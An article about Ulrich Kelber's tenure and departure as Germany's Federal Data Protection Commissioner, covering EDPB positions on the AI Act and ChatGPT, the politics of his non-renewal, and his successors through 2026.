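In June 2021, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Kelber held Germany's seat, issued a joint opinion on the draft AI Act with the European Data Protection Supervisor. They called for every member state to make its data protection authorities responsible for supervising AI, and for a ban on using AI to recognise people by their faces or other features in public places. The final Act restricts the police's use of such systems but leaves exceptions. The board took these positions as a whole, so they cannot be credited to Kelber personally.

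In April 2023, after the Italian ban, the board set up a taskforce on ChatGPT for national authorities to share their findings. Its report of May 2024, published while Kelber was acting commissioner, gave only preliminary views because the national investigations were still running. The taskforce wrote that OpenAI could not excuse a breach of the GDPR by saying that compliance was technically impossible. It also wrote that warning users about possible wrong answers was not enough, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Kelber's invented CV is an example of inaccurate personal data.

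Germany has decided against the model the board proposed. The government's bill to implement the AI Act makes the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the main supervisor. The financial regulator BaFin is to oversee AI in the financial services it already supervises. For especially sensitive uses, such as those in policing and migration, the Act requires supervision by a data protection authority or an equally independent body. The government chose to create an independent chamber within the Network Agency for these uses.

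One argument for choosing the Network Agency is that the AI Act is largely a product safety law, and the agency has experience in checking products on the market. A single federal agency also spares companies from dealing with seventeen data protection authorities. But the duplication that Kelber wanted to avoid remains. If a federal agency uses an AI system to process applications, the Network Agency can examine the system under the AI Act, and the BfDI still has to check under the GDPR what happens to the applicants' data.

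## Why did Kelber get no second term, and what followed?

Kelber wanted a second term and the law allowed one, but only the government could propose him. Since December 2021 the SPD had governed with the Greens and the FDP, a small pro-business party. According to people in that coalition, Kelber's own party refused to support a second term.

### From Kelber to his successor

Kelber's five-year term began on 7 January 2019 and ended in early January 2024. In December 2023, when no candidate had yet emerged, Bundestag President Bärbel Bas (SPD) asked him to stay on for up to six months. The legal news site LTO gives 6 July as the last possible day in *Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider soll neue Datenschutzbeauftragte werden* (2024), while heise online's *Data Protection* gives 7 July. The earlier date fits a term that began on 7 January.

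In mid-April the coalition agreed on Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, a law professor at the University of Bonn who belonged to no party. The cabinet proposed her on 8 May, according to the industry association Bitkom (2024), and the Bundestag elected her on 16 May. The vote was 476 to 100, with 70 abstentions, according to Aussiedlerbote's *German Parliament Chooses Specht-Riemenschneider as New Data Protection Officer*. The coalition had fewer than 420 seats, so more than 50 of her votes came from outside it.

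Kelber remained in office after that vote, because a new commissioner takes office only when the Federal President makes the appointment. This happened on 3 September, according to a BfDI press release (2024). In the meantime, the BfDI prepared a statement on data policy for the Bundestag's digital committee, dated 25 June. Some biographies, however, end Kelber's term on the day of the vote.

Germany had no Federal Commissioner for the eight weeks between Kelber's departure and Specht-Riemenschneider's appointment. In May, heise online had reported that a senior civil servant, Jürgen Müller, would run the authority if such a gap arose, but without the commissioner's European powers. Two years later, heise online's *New Federal Data Protection Officer found* confirmed that this problem had arisen and attributed it to the coalition's long deliberations. The deliberations cannot be the whole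 explanation, because the Bundestag elected Specht-Riemenschneider seven weeks before Kelber left office.

In 2013, when the SPD was about to join a government, it had wanted to avoid a vacancy in the commissioner's office. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundesdatenschutzbeauftragter Peter Schaar sollte kommissarisch im Amt bleiben* (2013), Gerold Reichenbach, who handled data protection for the parliamentary group, urged the interior minister to ask Schaar, the outgoing commissioner, to stay on while the succession was undecided.

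### Why the SPD dropped him

The main account of the decision comes from LTO, which reported in April 2024, citing unnamed people in the coalition, that Kelber would have liked another term but the SPD had denied him one. Asked for comment, the SPD group told LTO that the member responsible, Sebastian Hartmann, was in the United States and that it could not provide a statement. heise online later reported as fact that the SPD had denied Kelber a second term, without naming a source.

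The SPD's coalition partners chose Kelber's successor. Konstantin Kuhle and Konstantin von Notz, deputy leaders of the FDP and Green groups respectively, ran the search. Interior Minister Nancy Faeser (SPD), who formally proposed Specht-Riemenschneider to the cabinet, called her "outstandingly qualified", according to heise online's *Federal Cabinet officially proposes Specht-Riemenschneider as BfDI*. This was a reason for choosing her, but it does not explain why Kelber was dropped.

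The SPD parliamentary group had said more about Kelber when the Bundestag first elected him in 2018. It praised him, saying that hardly anyone else stood as firmly for the consistent enforcement of citizens' and consumers' rights.

Some of his supporters suspected that this now counted against him. LOAD, a liberal digital policy association, wrote in *Zum 40. Jahrestag des Volkszählungsurteils* (2023) that the government, "presumably" driven by the SPD, seemed to know only that it did not want a critical and independent commissioner. Fox (2024), in *Checks and Balances*, an editorial in a data protection journal, called Kelber competent and occasionally inconvenient. He pointed to Kelber's latest activity report, which used traffic-light colours to rate how far the government had followed the previous year's recommendations, and in which every rating was red.

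Fairly good circumstantial evidence supports this explanation. SPD politicians headed the Health Ministry, the Interior Ministry and the Chancellery, the departments with which Kelber had clashed most. Kelber also continued to criticise the electronic patient record. In heise online's *Kelber on patient files*, he called it "unacceptable" that the new version gave patients less detailed control over who could see their data.

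None of this proves a motive. A party may drop an incumbent to make a fresh start or to trade the post for something else in coalition talks. LOAD was guessing about the SPD's role, as its word "presumably" shows, and the people who spoke to LTO may have had their own reasons for blaming the SPD.

### The associations protest

The first protest came on 13 December 2023, before Kelber's regular term had ended. In *BfDI* (2023), the BvD, the professional association of data protection officers in companies and public authorities, called for him to be given a second term. Its chairman, Thomas Spaeing, said Kelber had always balanced citizens' rights against businesses' sensible use of data. Spaeing also wanted a transparent procedure and a quick decision, because some states had taken more than twelve months to fill the equivalent post.

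About twenty organisations followed with an open letter on 19 March 2024, *Protest gegen die Beschädigung des Amtes des/der Bundesbeauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit* (2024). They included the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, Wikimedia Deutschland, the German Informatics Society and noyb, the organisation of the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. Peter Schaar, commissioner until 2013, also signed.

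The signatories argued that the affair made it look as if a commissioner could earn a second term through political compliance rather than good work, and that every later commissioner would face the same pressure, even though the law protects the office from direct and indirect influence. They also complained that Germany had no transparent appointment procedure, which Article 53 of the GDPR requires. The government had not said why it did not want to propose Kelber again, which left room for speculation that damaged everyone involved, including the government.

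They asked for a quick decision and a law requiring a transparent process for choosing candidates, but they did not demand that Kelber stay.

### Did the government have a good answer?

It could have replied that nobody has a right to a second term. Schaar served ten years, but his successor, Andrea Voßhoff, served only five, and fixed terms would mean little if the government had to renew them.

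But the signatories were concerned with incentives. Kelber ordered the government's Press Office off Facebook in February 2023, less than a year before his term ended, when he needed that same government to propose him again. The order suggests that he was not easily deterred, but a more cautious commissioner might put off such a decision until after re-election.

The government could also have pointed to the independence of Kelber's successor, Specht-Riemenschneider. She belonged to no party, whereas Kelber had been an SPD member of the Bundestag until he took office. Until April 2024 she chaired the SVRV (2024), an expert council that advises the government on consumer policy.

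She did not turn out to be a loyalist either, so if the SPD wanted a less combative commissioner, it only partly got one. On her first day, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner wants to focus on AI, security and health*, she saw no reason to reconsider the case against the Press Office. She criticised the idea of moving supervision of the intelligence services to another body and, like Kelber, wanted data protection authorities to supervise AI. But Dachwitz noted in *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt* that she was clearly more willing than Kelber to compromise on the digitalisation of health care.

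The independence of Kelber's successor weakens the charge that the government wanted an obedient commissioner more than it eases the worry about incentives, because however good she was, future commissioners will remember that Kelber lost the job without a public explanation.

The complaint about the procedure is stronger. The Bundestag votes in public session, but it had only one candidate to vote on, whom two politicians had selected without an open competition. Kelber's own election in 2018 was no better, since the government sent his name to the Bundestag only the day before the vote.

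A transparent procedure would make it harder to drop an incumbent without giving a reason, but re-election would still depend on the government. A single, longer term would remove that dependence, though good commissioners would have to leave sooner than necessary.

### "Blinkered digitalization"

Shortly before leaving, Kelber published a farewell article on his authority's website. According to heise online's *BfDI Kelber*, he warned against "blinkered digitalization", in which getting a function to work matters more than anything else. He rejected the idea that data protection authorities oppose digital technology. "We data protection officers hate fax machines," he wrote, explaining that moving information between paper and computers causes errors.

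A claim about the July 2021 flood in the Ahr valley had upset Kelber most. Andreas Scheuer, then the CSU transport minister, told the tabloid *Bild* that data protection had prevented warnings by mobile phone. Kelber replied that Germany had chosen warning apps instead of cell broadcast, which sends a message to every phone in range of a mast, and that CSU ministers had expressly wanted this. Shortly before the flood, the NINA warning app reached only 11 percent of the population. Kelber considered Scheuer's claim typical of politicians who blame data protection for their own failures.

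Kelber's example of cell broadcast is a good one, because data protection was no obstacle to a system that needs no list of recipients. The electronic prescription is a harder case for him, because the BfDI did hold it up.

Kelber also rejected the claim that data protection prevents people from using data. He argued that encryption, pseudonyms and strict access rules already make many uses possible. In his view, newer slogans such as "data sovereignty" could add to the basic principles but not replace them. Those principles require organisations to collect only the data they need and to use it only for the stated purpose.

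Kelber complained that ministries did not use the confidential advice that the BfDI and the BSI, the federal IT security agency, offered them. With it, they could have dropped a bad idea early without losing face. But he said little about how slow the supervisory authorities themselves were, as heise online pointed out, and he avoided the question of whether official supervision is the best way to control companies.

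### Kelber since July 2024

Kelber has been an honorary professor of data ethics at the Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences since July 2019, according to *European companies must switch to competitive mode*, an interview published by the IT company Bechtle. The university translates the title as "adjunct professor" and lists him at its Centre for Ethics and Responsibility.

After leaving office he joined the European Academy for Freedom of Information and Data Protection (EAID), on whose behalf Schaar had signed the open letter. Kelber told heise online in the summer of 2024 that he could work there on questions outside a supervisory authority's immediate tasks. His other plans were open, but he wanted to help with "well-done digitalization" because he considered Germany "dangerously under-digitized".

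In the same interview he was blunter about his old opponents, the health policymakers. He suspected that they had felt so much pressure to show results after 20 years that they had chosen immature solutions, which would eventually halt the whole project. He had similar doubts about the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health data, including with researchers. He said it was not clear enough when patients had to consent or could opt out, or whether researchers needed everyone's data rather than a representative sample.

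Kelber also accused Meta of lobbying the German government with a false claim before he decided on the government's Facebook page. He said the company told the government that the BfDI had refused to talk, although there had been several rounds of talks. He gave no public advice to Specht-Riemenschneider, whom he called "an absolute expert".

By 2026 he believed data protection was under attack. Besides his article against the intelligence reform, he published a lecture in October whose title translates as "From Paul to Saul: how data protection in Germany (and the EU) is falling under the wheels, and what we should do about it". Kelber reverses the biblical story of Saul, who persecuted Christians before becoming the apostle Paul, to describe a former champion of data protection that now works against it. In a post on 16 October, Kelber (2026) wrote that people should not let the state governments,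 the federal government and the European Commission get away with dismantling an important fundamental right.

The Commission's main plan in this field is the digital omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and the AI Act. Critics of the package, including data protection authorities, regard it as an attack on both laws. Kelber's criticism of the Commission in the post was very probably aimed at the package, although he mentioned neither the omnibus nor AI.

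### Two successors in two years

Specht-Riemenschneider set out to change the tone more than the substance. When she took office, she said she did not want to be a "naysayer" and promised to show which solutions were possible within the law. She asked ministries to involve her authority early, which Kelber had often complained they did not do. She also thanked him for making data protection more visible.

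In March 2026, a year and a half after her appointment, she announced that she would resign for health reasons. She stayed on to prevent another gap like the one in 2024. On 14 April the internet industry association eco wrote to the CDU/CSU and SPD, which now governed together, stressing the political and economic importance of the post (*Nachbesetzung der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationssicherheit*, 2026). The two groups needed almost three months to agree on Moritz Hennemann of the University of Freiburg, whom the Bundestag elected in June.

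Specht-Riemenschneider was to remain in office until 30 September 2026, according to MLex's *Hennemann elected as Germany's new data protection commissioner* (2026). Biographies that end her term in March therefore confuse the announcement with her departure. Dachwitz dates Hennemann's start to the end of September and Rath (2026), in *Datenschutzbeauftragter Hennemann*, dates it to October, so the handover took place around the turn of the month.

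Hennemann's views differ more from Kelber's than Specht-Riemenschneider's did. In 2020 he called the GDPR an "innovation barrier", according to heise online, and in late 2025 he welcomed the digital omnibus. At his first press conference he said he hoped the reform would settle legal doubts about training AI, as Dachwitz reported in *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*. But he criticised government plans that would weaken freedom of information, and repeated Specht-Riemenschneider's constitutional objections to the intelligence reform.
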